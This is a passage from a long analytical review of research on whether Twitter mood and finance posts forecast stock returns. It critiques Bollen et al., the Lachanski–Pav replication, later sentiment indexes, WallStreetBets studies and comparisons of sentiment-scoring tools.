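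Bollen and colleagues scored the tweets with two tools. OpinionFinder compares the numbers of positive and negative tweets each day, using lists of 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words. GPOMS scores six moods, which they called Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. It starts from a psychological questionnaire with 72 mood words, a list they extended to 964 terms by finding words that often occur near the original ones on web pages. As a check, they looked at two events in November 2008. Calm dropped on the day before the presidential election and recovered on election day, and Happy jumped at Thanksgiving.

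They used Granger causality tests to check whether any of the seven series helped to forecast the Dow. Each test compared two models of the Dow's daily change. One used only the Dow's changes over the previous n days, and the other added one series' mood scores for the same days. The p-value is the probability that adding the scores would improve the fit at least as much if the scores had no predictive value. They tested each series for every n from 1 to 7, a total of 49 tests, on data from 28 February to 3 November 2008.

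Calm had p-values of 0.013, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.036 with two to five days of scores in the model, and 0.065 with six. Only two of the other 42 p-values were below 0.1. Bollen and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If the 49 tests were unrelated, there would be a 47 per cent probability of getting at least one p-value of 0.013 or lower by chance. The tests overlap heavily, because a model with three days of scores contains the model with two. If they amount to only seven separate tests, the probability is 9 per cent.

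Overlapping tests also produce runs of similar results. Thirteen of the 49 p-values are above 0.95, all for Alert or Kind. Unrelated tests would give two or three. The run of low p-values for Calm is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

It is also unclear which days the tests cover. The stated period contains about 174 trading days, but according to a footnote the Dow series has 64. The period from 1 August to 30 October 2008, for which the paper separately reports a p-value of 0.009 for Calm, has exactly 64 trading days.

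### Thirteen days out of fifteen

The figure that made the paper famous comes from a neural network. Bollen and colleagues trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. They gave it the Dow's last three values, either alone or with different combinations of mood scores:

| Inputs besides the Dow's last three values | Days with the right direction, out of 15 | Average error |
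|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1.94% |
| OpinionFinder | 11 | 1.95% |
| Calm | 13 | 1.83% |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 2.03% |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 2.13% |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 2.05% |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 1.85% |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 1.79% |

Calm therefore improved the forecast on two days. The seven networks with mood scores got an average of 10.3 days right, fewer than the network without any. (The abstract gives the accuracy as 87.6 per cent, apparently a misprint for 86.7.)

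Bollen and colleagues calculated a 0.32 per cent probability of getting 13 of the 15 days right by tossing a coin, or 3.4 per cent after allowing for the choice of test period. But the network without mood scores is a better benchmark than a coin. A network with a true hit rate of 11 out of 15 would get at least 13 days right about 19 per cent of the time, and Bollen and colleagues made seven attempts.

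The test period was not a fair sample either. The researchers chose it because prices had stabilized and nothing unusual happened, which no forecaster could have known on 30 November. Yet the Dow fell by 680 points on the first day. Two of them had also already worked with data from those days. *Modeling public mood and emotion* (Bollen, Pepe and Mao, 2009) scored six moods in tweets from 1 August to 20 December 2008, which includes all 15 test days, and compared them with stock market indices.

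If the accuracy had lasted, it would have been very profitable. By the earlier conversion from hit rates, a trader who is right on 86.7 per cent of days has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 11 if returns are normally distributed. Steven Pav, a specialist in the statistics of trading strategies, got a figure above 8 in a simulation, and a later estimate that allowed for trading costs was still above 5. A hedge fund that hired two of the authors as consultants closed within a year. This is good evidence that nobody could forecast the Dow with 86.7 per cent accuracy for long. However, the test covered only 15 days, so the result is also compatible with a true hit rate of about 60 per cent.

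### Rebuilding the series

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to replicate the Granger tests for the same period. Earlier attempts had used later tweets, so they could have failed because traders had read the original paper and removed the effect. Lachanski and Pav bought the tweets from Twitter, using the same search phrases. They estimated that they had about 90 per cent of the original sample and that users had deleted the rest.

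They could not use the original scores, because the GPOMS algorithm is proprietary. Instead they made their own lists of composed and anxious words and scored each tweet as

(composed words − anxious words) / (composed words + anxious words),

then averaged over all the day's tweets. They also scored the tweets with an off-the-shelf sentiment program. The two series had a correlation of 0.61. They preferred the word-count series because it looked more like the published chart of Calm.

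#### A mood score that contains the future

Bollen and colleagues put their mood series on a common scale by comparing each day's score with the average from k days before to k days after, so each adjusted score uses later information. Suppose k is 1 and the mood is 0 on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday the market crashes and the mood falls to −3. The three-day average is −1, so Tuesday's adjusted score is +1. Tuesday looks unusually calm only because people panicked on Wednesday, yet that calm seems to forecast the crash.

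Lachanski and Pav worked out the size of the effect when the market moves the mood on the same day but the mood forecasts nothing. The adjusted score then has a correlation with the next day's change in the Dow of roughly

−c / (2k + 1),

where c is the same-day correlation between mood and market. If c is 0.7 and k is 4, the false correlation is about −0.08. On daily data this would look like a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 for a trader who bets against calm.

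It is not clear that this mistake produced the published result. Bollen and colleagues did not disclose k or say whether the Granger tests used the adjusted scores, and they wrote in the journal version that the neural network did not use them. The mistake would also make calm appear to come before market falls, whereas they described it as coming before rises. When Lachanski and Pav adjusted their own word-count series in the same way, its p-values in the original window rose to between 0.16 and 0.70.

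#### An unexplained starting date

Bollen and colleagues had access to tweets from 2006 onwards but started on 28 February 2008, without giving a reason. Lachanski and Pav started on 19 July 2007, the first date after which every day had at least one usable tweet. They chose it before running any tests, and it gave them 10.7 million tweets up to the end of 2008. The p-values for the word-count series, without the adjustment, were as follows:

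| Days of mood scores in the model | Original Calm, 28 February to 3 November 2008 | Rebuilt series, same period | Rebuilt series, 19 July 2007 to 3 November 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

The rebuilt series partly reproduces the original finding in the original period. All five p-values are below 0.1, but only one is below 0.05. They also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each is the lowest of three that Lachanski and Pav got by treating weekend tweets in different ways. In the model with the lowest p-value, the effect of calm changes sign from one day's score to the next, and only the scores from three and five days earlier are individually significant.

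In the longer period, none of the p-values is below 0.1. A real and stable effect should become clearer with nearly twice as many days, so Lachanski and Pav suspected that the starting date had been chosen to produce low p-values. But the early data are probably poorer. By rough arithmetic, there were fewer than 8,000 usable tweets a day before 28 February 2008, compared with about 30,000 afterwards, and most contained no mood words. Noise in the early scores would make even a real relationship harder to detect. Another possibility is that mood matters mainly in recessions, as Diego García found for newspaper columns.

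#### The out-of-sample test

Lachanski and Pav also forecast the Dow's daily changes on the 40 trading days from 4 November to 31 December 2008. They used a linear model and a more flexible one, each with and without the mood scores:

| Model and start of the data used to fit it | Days right without mood | Days right with mood | Typical error without mood (points) | Typical error with mood (points) |
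|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, July 2007 | 24 | 25 | 273.5 | 272.7 |
| Flexible, July 2007 | 27 | 23 | 331.1 | 295.7 |
| Linear, February 2008 | 24 | 24 | 273.3 | 264.3 |
| Flexible, February 2008 | 20 | 22 | 440.5 | 335.5 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). A random walk, which forecasts no change, would have had a typical error of about 286 points, and both flexible models did worse than that even with mood scores. The linear models did better than the random walk, mainly because the Dow's past changes helped to forecast its next ones in 2008. For the same reason, a coin toss was the wrong benchmark for the original network.

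Lachanski and Pav found no significant improvement in the number of days forecast correctly and concluded that Twitter mood did not predict the market. Their results support the hypothesis slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Adding mood scores reduced the forecast error in all four comparisons, whereas adding a signal with no predictive value usually increases it. In the linear model fitted from February 2008, the mean squared forecast error fell by 6.5 per cent. They did not test whether these reductions were significant, and one or two large market moves could account for them, because the forecasts covered only 40 days in a volatile period.

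#### What the replication refutes

The replication undermines the claim that the public's calmness forecasts the Dow in a stable and usable way. With a reasonable substitute for the original score, the results were borderline in the original window and not significant in a longer one. The replication does not show that Bollen and colleagues misreported their p-values, since nobody outside the team could recompute the GPOMS scores. It also did not test posts that discuss shares. Lachanski and Pav read 3,000 of the tweets and found none that mentioned anything relevant to a company's value.

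Lachanski and Pav wrote that they had contacted Bollen and colleagues repeatedly since 2012 without receiving a meaningful response. By 2015 Mao and Bollen were working with Scott Counts on a different measure, online "bullishness". According to Lachanski and Pav, that study's results resemble those of other research on investor sentiment, whereas the delayed effect of calm does not.

### Indexes built from posts about finance

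Three more recent teams scored text about markets and companies instead of general mood, and each covered at least nine years. In *More than Words: Twitter Chatter and Financial Market Sentiment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Adams, Ajello and colleagues (2023) built an index from tweets about finance and credit. In *Investor sentiment and stock returns*, Lachana and Schröder (2025) compared articles on Seeking Alpha with those in the Wall Street Journal. Cookson and colleagues combined posts from StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha into one index of sentiment and one of attention.

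All three forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The table shows how much the next day's return differed when each signal was one standard deviation higher. The last column uses the earlier formula to convert the strength of the statistical evidence into a yearly Sharpe ratio.

| Signal | Trading days | Difference in next day's return | Standard errors from zero | Implied Sharpe ratio before costs |
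|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues: overnight gloom on Twitter | 2,956 | −0.06% | about 3 | 0.9 |
| Lachana and Schröder: pessimism on Seeking Alpha | 3,776 | −0.09% | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Lachana and Schröder: pessimism in the Wall Street Journal | 3,776 | −0.05% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Cookson and colleagues: sentiment | 2,267 | −0.11% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Cookson and colleagues: attention | 2,267 | −0.07% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

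These are plausible sizes for a real signal, but the researchers estimated all of them on the same data the signals are supposed to forecast, so a trader should expect less. The results also differ in direction, with market falls following gloomy text in the first two studies but cheerful posts in the third.

#### Overnight tweets and the next day's trading

Adams and colleagues collected 4.3 million tweets from September 2011 to April 2023. Each tweet contained at least one word from each of three groups, which roughly cover financial contracts, institutions, and actions or contract terms. They scored the tweets with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text that dates from 2019, so a trader could not have calculated these scores during the first eight years of the sample.

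The researchers averaged the scores of all tweets between 4 pm, when the stock market closes, and 9 am the next day, and compared the average with the S&P 500's return from that day's open to its close. This timing seems to rule out tweets written in response to that day's trading. Gloomier tweets came before lower returns, even after the researchers controlled for newspaper sentiment, the previous day's return, the overnight change in the index, expected volatility and other standard predictors.

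The opening price may be a problem. When the regressions include the overnight change in the S&P 500, it strongly predicts the return during the day, with a coefficient of 0.52, and the share of variance explained rises from 0.4 to 8 per cent. A daily forecast that good would support a Sharpe ratio above 4, which is not credible for such a simple rule. More likely, the opening level of the index is out of date. Some of the 500 shares have not yet traded when the market opens, so the index still includes their prices from the day before, and part of the overnight move then appears as a return during the day.

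If so, overnight tweets may partly appear to forecast a move that had already happened. Controlling for the measured overnight change would remove only some of this effect, because that measure is incomplete. Repeating the test with the price of a fund or futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 would show whether this happens, since traders can buy and sell these at the opening.

The signal also fades quickly. A full day's index has no significant relation to the next day's return. Adams and colleagues did not follow prices beyond the close, so they could not tell whether the falls reversed.

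The backtest appears only in a footnote. A trader buys the index at the opening if overnight sentiment is positive, sells short if it is negative, and closes the position at the end of the day. The trader reportedly did better than someone who bought every day, but the footnote gives no figures and does not mention trading costs. A gain of 0.06 per cent a day would cover the two daily trades if each cost less than 0.03 per cent of its value. That is realistic for the S&P 500, provided the trader could trade at the assumed opening price.

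Adams and colleagues also tested whether tweets forecast the market's surprise at the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, measured by how much market interest rates moved in the half hour around the announcement. When the decision was tighter than expected, gloomier tweets beforehand went with larger surprises and explained between 10 and 32 per cent of the variation, depending on the measure. They found no relation when the decision was looser than expected, or across all decisions together. Because traders do not know beforehand which kind of surprise is coming, they could not have used the tweets to bet on the direction of interest rates. At most, the tweets indicated how large the move might be if the decision was tighter than expected.

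#### Seeking Alpha against the Wall Street Journal

Lachana and Schröder compared 76,135 articles from the "Today's Market" section of Seeking Alpha with 3,776 daily "Markets" columns from the Wall Street Journal, covering 2006 to 2020. For each source, they calculated pessimism as the share of negative words minus the share of positive words, using a dictionary made for financial texts. Their regressions control for the returns and squared returns of the previous five days and for the day of the week.

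When pessimism on Seeking Alpha was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500's return was 0.092 percentage points lower the next day and a total of 0.080 points higher over the following four days. Tetlock found the same pattern in newspaper columns from the 1980s and 1990s. The reversal fits temporary price pressure from noise traders better than a slow reaction to news.

Lachana and Schröder reexamined the data from an earlier study of newspaper columns and found that the relation between the columns and the stock market had weakened over time. This may be an example of what Timmermann and Granger describe, that patterns disappear once they are published, though the data cannot show why.

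Seeking Alpha's advantage remained when they used subsets of articles that matched the Wall Street Journal's columns in number of authors, length or volume, but it disappeared when they matched the share of emotional words. They therefore attributed part of the advantage to the more expressive language of online authors. They also found a stronger relation for articles that appeared during trading hours.

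That last finding weakens the case for a forecast. Lachana and Schröder measured each day's sentiment from articles published between 4 pm the day before and 4 pm that day, and compared it with that day's return. Some of the articles therefore appeared while the market was already moving. Lachana and Schröder argue that Seeking Alpha's authors mostly reflect on past events and seldom report news, and after further tests they concluded that authors' reactions to the day's prices were unlikely to explain the result. Even so, the articles most strongly related to returns appeared after the previous day's close, too late for a trader who wants to act at that close.

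Other market-wide studies have found that sentiment has no forecasting ability. Gan and colleagues, whom Lachana and Schröder cite, used Thomson Reuters sentiment indexes for 2012 to 2017 and found that neither the traditional nor the social media index had significant predictive power.

### An index with company news removed

Cookson and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate social media from the news. They used posts from 2013 to 2021 about the 1,500 companies that StockTwits users discuss most. Their paper is a draft from March 2025, which the American Economic Association posted for its 2026 conference.

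To build the indexes, they first estimated how much of each company's daily sentiment or attention on each platform could be explained by its average in the previous year and by any news coverage, earnings announcements or regulatory filings in the past week. They kept only the unexplained part and averaged it across companies, giving larger companies more weight. They then combined the platforms into a single index with a standard statistical method. The results were similar without the adjustment for news, but when every company counted equally, sentiment no longer significantly forecast the next day's return.

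The posts seem to follow the market more than they lead it. Sentiment was higher after days on which the market rose, and attention was higher after days of heavy trading. After the S&P 500 fell by 2 per cent or more in a day, sentiment dropped sharply and attention increased, but rises of the same size had no clear effect on either. Of the two cases that Tetlock described, this looks more like the one in which people post gloomily because prices have already dropped.

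#### How much of the reversal is real?

When sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500's return was 0.52 points higher on the same day, 0.11 points lower the next day, and a further 0.27 points lower over the following 19 trading days. High attention was followed by a loss of 0.07 points the next day, but the further losses were not statistically significant.

The longer reversal may be partly an artefact, for a reason similar to the flaw in Bollen's mood scores. The regressions compare each day with the average for its calendar quarter, which includes that day and later ones. A day of high sentiment usually has a high return, which raises the quarter's average and makes the following days' returns look lower. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the effect is about 0.52/63, or 0.008 points a day. Over 19 days it could reach 0.16 points, more than half of the reported 0.27.

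The results fit this explanation. When Cookson and colleagues compared each day with its month instead of its quarter, the reversal over 15 days increased from 0.38 to 0.61 points. A shorter comparison period makes the distortion larger, although they took the similar results with monthly averages as a sign of robustness. The distortion affects the next day's return much less.

#### A Sharpe ratio of 1.2

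Their trading test avoids this problem because it does not use quarterly or monthly averages. For each month from February 2013 to December 2021, they estimated the relation between the indexes and the next day's return using only data through the previous month. They then forecast each day's return, and the trader invested more in the S&P 500 when the forecast was higher. She could hold up to twice her capital in the index or bet up to her full capital on a fall.

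Over 2,246 days, the strategy earned 4.6 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.22. With a standard error of about 0.34, that ratio is clearly above zero. The best year was 2013, when the strategy gained nearly 10 per cent even though the regressions were fitted on the least data. Without 2013, the average gain would still have been about 3.9 per cent a year.

Cookson and colleagues do not deduct trading costs from these figures. The average gain is about 0.018 per cent a day. A trader who changes her position by a quarter of her capital each day, at a cost of 0.01 per cent of the amount traded, would lose about a seventh of that gain. They also tested a version that trades less by following the average position of the past five days, and its Sharpe ratio was still 1.08. Trading costs are therefore unlikely to erase the gain.

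A more important problem is that the paper compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio of 1.22 with the stock market's long-run ratio of 0.3 to 0.5, although the strategy ran during an exceptionally good period for American shares. The paper's own regression of the strategy's returns on the market's implies that the market earned almost 16 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of about 15 per cent. The market's Sharpe ratio was therefore about 1.0, which investors could have obtained by holding an index fund.

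The strategy could still be useful alongside such a fund, because its returns only partly follow the market's. After Cookson and colleagues removed the part due to market exposure, 3.1 per cent a year remained, with a ratio of 0.83. Adding the strategy to an index fund would have raised the Sharpe ratio from about 1.0 to about 1.3.

It is less certain that the gain comes from social media. Sentiment rises and falls with the same day's return, and daily market returns sometimes partly reverse the next day. By their description, Cookson and colleagues control for returns up to the day before the posts, but not for the return on the day of the posts. If the market usually reversed a fifth of each day's move, the posts would appear to forecast the next day's return as well as they did (0.11 is about a fifth of 0.52), even if they contained no information that wasn't already in the price.

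They adjust the strategy's profits for the market's return on the day of the posts, and most of the profit remains. But this adjustment detects only a difference between profits after market falls and after rises. A trader who bets on reversals earns money after both, so the adjustment would miss most of her profit. A better test would run the same monthly procedure with the day's return as the only signal, then check how much the posts add.

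## Posts about individual stocks

Researchers who study a market-wide index have one return a day to forecast. If they score posts by company, they have hundreds, and can ask the narrower question of whether the shares with the most favourable posts today do better tomorrow than the other shares people were discussing.

The data form a panel, a table with one row for each company on each day. A typical regression is

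rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β₁Sᵢ,ₜ + β₂Aᵢ,ₜ + controls + cᵢ + dₜ + eᵢ,ₜ₊₁,

where r is company i's abnormal return on the next day (its return minus the market's), S is its sentiment and A its attention. The controls usually cover recent returns, volatility and news about the company. The constant cᵢ absorbs the company's average return, and dₜ absorbs anything that moved all the shares on the same day. Other researchers rank the shares by sentiment every day, buy the top tenth, sell the bottom tenth short and hold both for a day. This doesn't assume a straight-line relation, and the result is a trading profit, though before costs.

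A panel of many stocks can detect effects too small to find in a single asset. *The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used about 815,000 company-days from 2012 to 2021. When sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the next day's abnormal return was 0.061 percentage points higher on average. Abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 7.1 per cent, so ten years of data on a single share would give a standard error of about 0.14 points, more than twice the effect. The standard error in the panel was 0.009 points.

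Because dₜ removes the day's common movement, the panel regression shows which shares will do better than others but not whether the market will rise. Having data on 1,500 companies can also make an estimate look very precise even if the pattern depends on a single boom within the ten years covered. Finally, the estimate is an average, and small, volatile companies may account for most of the effect.

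### Message boards in 2000

Antweiler and Frank (2001), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise*, collected 1.56 million messages posted during 2000 on the message boards Yahoo! Finance and Raging Bull about 45 large companies, 30 from the Dow and 15 from an index of internet companies. They sorted 1,000 messages by hand into buy, hold and sell, and used these to train two algorithms to classify the rest. One was naive Bayes, which learns how often each word occurs in each class and combines the odds as if words occurred independently.

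The people posting judged the market poorly. Throughout 2000 their messages were more bullish about the internet companies than about the Dow companies, yet the internet index lost more than 40 per cent that year and the Dow about 5 per cent. The draft found no special ability to forecast returns, but the published version, Antweiler and Frank (2004), reports a statistically significant but economically small effect on returns. One year of 45 companies gives about 11,000 company-days. If their daily returns had a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the standard error would be about 0.04 percentage points, so Antweiler and Frank could barely have detected an effect the size of the one in *The Social Signal*.

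They found clearer results for trading activity. Higher volatility and higher trading volume, especially in small trades, followed days with unusually many messages. These relationships held after they controlled for Wall Street Journal articles. In the published version, disagreement among the messages was also associated with heavier trading.

A companion paper, Antweiler and Frank's *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns* (2002), covered a longer period, using more than 35 million Yahoo! Finance messages from 1999 to 2001. It found that the most discussed shares had unusually high volatility and unusually poor returns afterwards. Company size, recent performance and how easily the shares traded did not explain the difference.

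Other studies found that the tone of messages did not help to forecast returns. Tumarkin and Whitelaw (2001), in *News or Noise*, studied internet-service companies on Raging Bull and found that market activity helped to forecast posting, but posting did not forecast returns. Kim and Kim (2014), in *Investor sentiment from internet message postings and the predictability of stock returns*, reached the same conclusion from 32 million messages about 91 companies over six years. They found that sentiment followed past prices and did not forecast returns, volatility or volume. Kim and Kim tested the tone of the messages, whereas Antweiler and Frank forecast volatility mainly from their number, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

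### Longer articles and shorter horizons

The first prominent evidence that posts help to forecast stock returns came from articles on Seeking Alpha, which the site moderates lightly. In 2014 Chen, De, Hu and Hwang measured the share of negative words in articles about each company. According to the teaching notes *Masterclass // Social media and finance*, a higher share predicts lower future returns. Chen and co-authors found the same for readers' comments. They also found that both articles and comments forecast earnings surprises, the gaps between companies' reported profits and what analysts expected.

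The earnings result matters more than the returns result. Pessimistic readers can temporarily push down a share price by selling, but they cannot reduce the company's profits, so the articles must have contained some information that analysts had missed. However, Chen and co-authors measured returns over about three months, long enough for differences in risk between companies to affect them.

Renault (2017) studied much shorter periods on StockTwits. According to *The price impact of tweets* (Yang, Fernandez-Perez and Indriawan, 2024), he found that the change in investor sentiment during the first half hour of trading forecast the return of an S&P 500 index fund in the last half hour. The time between the signal and the trade rules out the simplest kind of look-ahead bias. But the test covers only the market as a whole, so it lacks the statistical advantages of a panel of stocks.

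Yang and colleagues examined 2.18 million tweets about the same fund from August 2012 to December 2018. Purchases raised its price more when the tweets were more bullish or more numerous, and sales lowered it more when the tweets were bearish. The effect of a change in sentiment disappeared after about two days. The reversal and Renault's interpretation, that noise traders act on their mood during the day, are consistent with temporary price pressure.

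### Three platforms compared

Most researchers study a single site, so differences between their results may come from the site. Cookson and colleagues compared StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha for the same companies and days. For each company, they averaged the sentiment of all posts from one market close to the next. They defined attention as the company's share of all posts on the platform that day.

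They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of several series that accounts for the most variation in them, to measure how much the platforms had in common. For three unrelated series, this average accounts for a third of the variation. It accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in attention but only 39 per cent in sentiment. The correlation between StockTwits and Twitter was 0.60 for attention and 0.13 for sentiment. People on different sites therefore tended to discuss the same companies on the same day, but they hardly agreed on whether to buy them.

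Part of the disagreement could come from the different programs that score each site's posts. To check this, Cookson and colleagues compared groups of users within StockTwits, such as professionals and novices, whose posts were all scored by the same program. The groups still disagreed in sentiment. The common component accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in sentiment, compared with 84 per cent for attention, and five unrelated groups would give 20 per cent.

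The next table shows the relation with the next day's abnormal return, in percentage points, when each signal is one standard deviation higher:

| Source of the posts | Sentiment | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Component common to all three | +0.061 | −0.131 |
| StockTwits | +0.053 | −0.151 |
| Twitter | +0.022 | −0.010 (not significant) |
| Seeking Alpha | +0.081 | −0.015 (not significant) |

The sentiment of Dow Jones news stories had a coefficient of 0.078 in the same regression, so posts forecast about as well as professional news did. Favourable posts about a company came before a rise in its stock relative to other companies' stocks, whereas the same team found that general cheerfulness came before a fall in the market as a whole.

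The weights in the common component come from the whole sample, so a trader in 2013 could not have known them. When Cookson and colleagues set the weights using only the previous year's data, the results were very similar.

#### What happens after the first day

Returns partly reversed over the 20 trading days after high attention, but not after high sentiment. A company's shares rose by about 4 points more on days when it was in the top third for attention than on days when it was in the bottom third, then lost about 1.5 points over the next three weeks. These patterns are consistent with prices slowly absorbing information in sentiment, and with attention putting only temporary pressure on prices. Small investors were also net buyers on high-attention days, and their buying faded quickly.

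An earlier version of *The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much buying by small investors the posts could explain, then followed returns after that buying. The gains after sentiment-driven buying quickly reversed, and attention-driven buying came before a loss of 0.87 points over 20 days. The finding on attention held in the later version, which used a different method, but the finding on sentiment did not.

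Another weakness of both results, shared with the team's market-wide study, is that the regressions do not control for the return on the day of the posts. Attention one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of 3.6 points that day and a fall of 0.13 points the next. If shares that jump usually lose about a thirtieth of the gain the next day, attention adds nothing to a forecast based on the price alone.

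An ordinary price reversal would hide a positive effect of sentiment and could not create one. But Cookson and colleagues found that sentiment was informative only around company news. After news, prices sometimes keep moving in the same direction for another day, as Tetlock and colleagues found for stories on the Dow Jones newswire. Favourable posts might therefore only reflect a rise in the share price on good news. Adding the day's own return to the regression would show how much of the 0.061 remains.

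#### Could anyone have traded on it?

The sentiment coefficient is 6.8 standard errors from zero, which over ten years implies an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2 before costs. If the scores are normally distributed, the average scores of the top and bottom tenths of shares are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so buying one group and selling the other short would gain about 0.21 per cent a day.

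Trading costs would probably take up most of this gain. The correlation between one day's sentiment and the next day's is only 0.1 to 0.25, so the trader has to replace most of both portfolios every day. Replacing them completely means trading four times the value of one portfolio, and a cost of about 0.05 per cent per trade would eliminate the gain. More than two thirds of the companies that StockTwits users discuss most are worth less than $2 billion, and their shares often cost more than 0.05 per cent to trade. Tetlock and colleagues reported that reasonable trading costs could also eliminate the profits from trading each day on negative words in news stories.

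The losses after high attention build up over weeks, so a trader could hold each position longer and pay less in trading costs. But she would have to sell short the shares most talked about online. Lenders charge high fees for these shares when many people want to borrow them, and she would lose money if enthusiasm kept pushing their prices up.

Cookson and colleagues selected the 1,500 companies with the most StockTwits posts between 2010 and 2021. A company can therefore be in the 2012 data because of posts written in 2021, so nobody could have chosen this sample in 2012. They also dropped company-days with fewer than ten StockTwits posts, about 70 per cent of the total, although a trader could have applied that rule at the time. Outsiders cannot easily recheck the results, because the platforms and data vendors own the original data. *Code and Data from "The Social Signal"* (Cookson, 2024)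 supplies the programs with stand-in data.

### A longer message limit

On 8 May 2019, StockTwits raised its message limit from 140 characters to 1,000. Twitter and Seeking Alpha changed nothing on that date, so they can serve as a comparison. If posts contain real information, the higher limit should improve forecasts based on StockTwits posts but not those based on posts from the other two platforms.

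StockTwits sentiment forecast next-day returns modestly better after the change. Sentiment one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.03 points higher in the year before the change and 0.10 points higher in the year after, an increase of about two standard errors. The increase was 0.14 points for the quarter of company-days with the longest messages, and close to zero for Twitter and Seeking Alpha. Users who described themselves as professionals, whose sentiment forecast returns best, already wrote the longest messages and lengthened theirs the most.

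The comparison year ends in May 2020, so it includes the pandemic crash, and the improvement lasted only until about then. Longer messages may also be easier for a program to score. Cookson and colleagues repeated the test with messages that users had labelled bullish or bearish themselves. The estimates were similar but, with fewer messages, no longer statistically significant.

### WallStreetBets and GameStop

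WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum where members post their trades, jokes and, sometimes, long "due diligence" reports that argue for buying a share. Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2021), in *The market consequences of investment advice on Reddit's Wallstreetbets*, followed share prices after these reports. The average buy recommendation came with a gain of 1.1 per cent over two days, then a further 2 per cent over the next month and nearly 5 per cent over the next quarter. The paper's first draft covered 1,878 reports from 2018 to 2020, according to LeCompte in *Wallstreetbets Contributors and Users Skilled*.

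These gains exceed ordinary trading costs. A reader who bought two days after each report and sold a month later would make only two trades per report, so even a cost of 0.5 per cent per trade would leave about half of the 2 per cent gain.

In late January 2021, members of the forum bought shares of GameStop, a video-game retailer that several hedge funds had sold short. The price rose so fast that the funds had to buy shares back to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further, a pattern traders call a short squeeze. The forum gained millions of members and worldwide publicity.

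In the published version, *Place Your Bets*, Bradley and colleagues report that recommendations predicted returns and news about companies' cash flows before the squeeze, but not afterwards. The decline was concentrated in reports that argued a share would rise because of buying pressure or that covered shares already attracting attention, and such reports became more common after the squeeze. Quoted in Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, they doubt that following every recommendation would earn abnormal returns in future, though a reader who can tell good reports from bad might still profit.

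Cookson and colleagues found a similar break on the other three platforms. The coefficient on the common component of sentiment was 0.111 in the eleven months before January 2021 and slightly below zero in the eleven months after. On StockTwits, the coefficient for users who joined in 2020 or later fell from 0.101 to zero, while for those who had joined earlier it stayed near 0.04. The newer users' posts about short squeezes rose from about 4,300 a month to more than 17,000.

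Cookson and colleagues attribute the break to the arrival of inexperienced users. But in 2020 the newer users had been better forecasters than the older ones, by a factor of more than two. The older users' coefficient, which was positive and significant in earlier years, was not significantly different from zero in this window, either before or after the squeeze. Their direct test of whether the two groups had changed differently gave a result that was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

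The boom in speculative shares is another possible explanation. These shares rose through 2020 and fell during much of 2021, so enthusiastic posts about them would have seemed to predict returns well in the first period and badly in the second, whoever wrote them. The regressions control for the market's movement, but not for movements shared by a group of popular shares. Bradley and colleagues' evidence on cash flows is harder to explain this way, because a speculative boom does not improve companies' results.

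WallStreetBets' signals also differ in sign from those of the other sites. In data from 2018 to 2021, Cookson and colleagues found that its sentiment did not forecast returns, and that high attention came before gains. Wildi, in *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets*, found little or no signal about future prices in the forum's sentiment or its due diligence reports, except for "meme" shares such as GameStop and AMC, a cinema chain. A few extreme cases like these can make the average return after high attention positive.

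### Word lists against trained classifiers

All these results depend on a program that turns words into scores. In *How to gauge investor behavior*, Ballinari and Behrendt (2021) compared nine such programs on the same 30.5 million tweets and 9.9 million StockTwits messages about 360 large companies, posted from 2011 to 2017.

Five of the nine methods used dictionaries, which are lists of positive and negative words for a computer to count. The Harvard-IV list is for general use, and almost three quarters of its negative words, including "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not necessarily negative in a financial text. Loughran and McDonald built their list from companies' annual reports, so it lacks slang and emoticons. VADER is a general list made for social media. Renault made two lists from StockTwits messages that users had labelled bullish or bearish. A computer chose the words for the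 first list from their frequencies, and it classed "commodity" as negative because commodity prices were falling at the time. Renault therefore checked words by hand for the second list, which has 543 positive and 768 negative terms.

The other four programs were classifiers that learn from examples. Ballinari and Behrendt trained naive Bayes and a similar method, maximum entropy, on labelled StockTwits messages. DeepMoji is a neural network trained to predict the emoticons in tweets. Deep-MLSA is another neural network, which won a 2016 competition for scoring the sentiment of tweets.

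Each day Ballinari and Behrendt bought the tenth of shares with the highest sentiment on the previous day and sold short the tenth with the lowest. The table gives the yearly return after adjustment for four standard sources of risk and return, ignoring trading costs:

| Program | Type | StockTwits | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault, checked by hand | Finance dictionary | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Deep-MLSA | Neural network | 4.9% | 2.1% |
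| DeepMoji | Neural network | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| VADER | General dictionary | 2.9% | −0.3% |
| Naive Bayes | Classifier | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| Loughran and McDonald | Finance dictionary | 2.9% | 1.4% |
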